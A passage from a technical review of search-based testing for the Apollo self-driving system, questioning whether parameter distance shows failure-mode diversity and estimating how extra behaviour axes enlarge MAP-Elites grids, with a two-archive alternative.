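| Highway | 18.3% | 15.1% | 0.317 | 0.292 |
| Countryside | 30.1% | 27.2% | 0.319 | 0.297 |
| City | 19.8% | 16.3% | 0.315 | 0.292 |

Parameter distance fell by 7–9%, to about the same level as in the version that used a genetic algorithm instead. Liang and colleagues conclude that PtoP finds fewer failure modes without the spreading step.

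The numbers do not support this conclusion. Parameter distance measures how spread out the starts are, so removing the spreading step would probably reduce it whether or not any failure modes disappeared. The violation rate is better evidence that the step helps, because without the step it fell by about 3 percentage points or more on every map. Spreading the starts therefore helped find more failures, but perhaps not more kinds of failure.

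Parameter distance depends only weakly on the crash itself. Each scenario has 21 road users, including the car under test. Suppose Apollo hits the same cyclist in the same way in two scenarios, and only the other 19 road users start in different places. If all starting values vary independently and by the same amount, the squared distance between these scenarios is on average 19/21 of that between two unrelated ones, so the distance is about √(19/21), or 95%, of the usual value. By this measure, a collection that repeats one crash among different bystanders would look almost as varied as a collection of unrelated crashes.

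The researchers also examined six incidents by hand, which gives better evidence about failure modes. In three of them, a cyclist moved into Apollo's lane and Apollo hit the cyclist. One was at a junction, one on a two-lane road and one on a four-lane road, so they would be far apart if compared by starting position. But if Apollo reacts too late whenever a cyclist changes lanes, one repair might prevent all three. In another incident, Apollo stood still behind two crashed cars although the lane to its right was free, which looks like a separate weakness. Counting such weaknesses with and without the spreading step would test the claim about failure modes directly.

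### What an extra axis costs

Putting settings and behaviour on one grid multiplies the number of cells. With 25 intervals per axis, two axes give 625 cells, three give 15,625 and four give 390,625. *Dynasto* had a budget of 4,000 evaluations, enough to fill about 1% of the four-axis grid even if every run reached a new cell.

SETBVE could use four axes because the functions it tests run almost instantly. On calendar dates, one version found up to 7,820 cells that another method missed. If each pair of inputs required two drives of two minutes, visiting those cells once would take 7,820 × 4 minutes, or about 22 days.

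An outcome axis with few values needs fewer extra runs. The collision axis for the robot arm had two values, so it only doubled the grid. If a tester instead added an axis for 12 known crash patterns to a 10 by 10 setting grid, the grid would grow from 100 cells to 1,200. If random runs were equally likely to land in any cell, filling the original 100 would take about 520 runs on average, and filling all 1,200 would take about 9,200, which is 18 times as many runs for 12 times as many cells. Real crash patterns would take longer because some are much rarer than others. MAP-Elites would also pick each useful elite less often as more cells filled up.

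Grouping the failures after the search avoids this problem, but the groups then cannot guide the search. To guide it by both settings and behaviour, a tester could keep two archives, one with the 100 setting cells and one with a cell for each of the 12 crash patterns, and enter every run in both. This makes 112 cells instead of 1,200. A crash replaced by a worse one in its setting cell could stay in the other archive as the example of its pattern, and the search could draw parents from either archive. The tester would lose a failure only when both archives hold a worse one in its cell, but the lost failure might be the only example of a fault.
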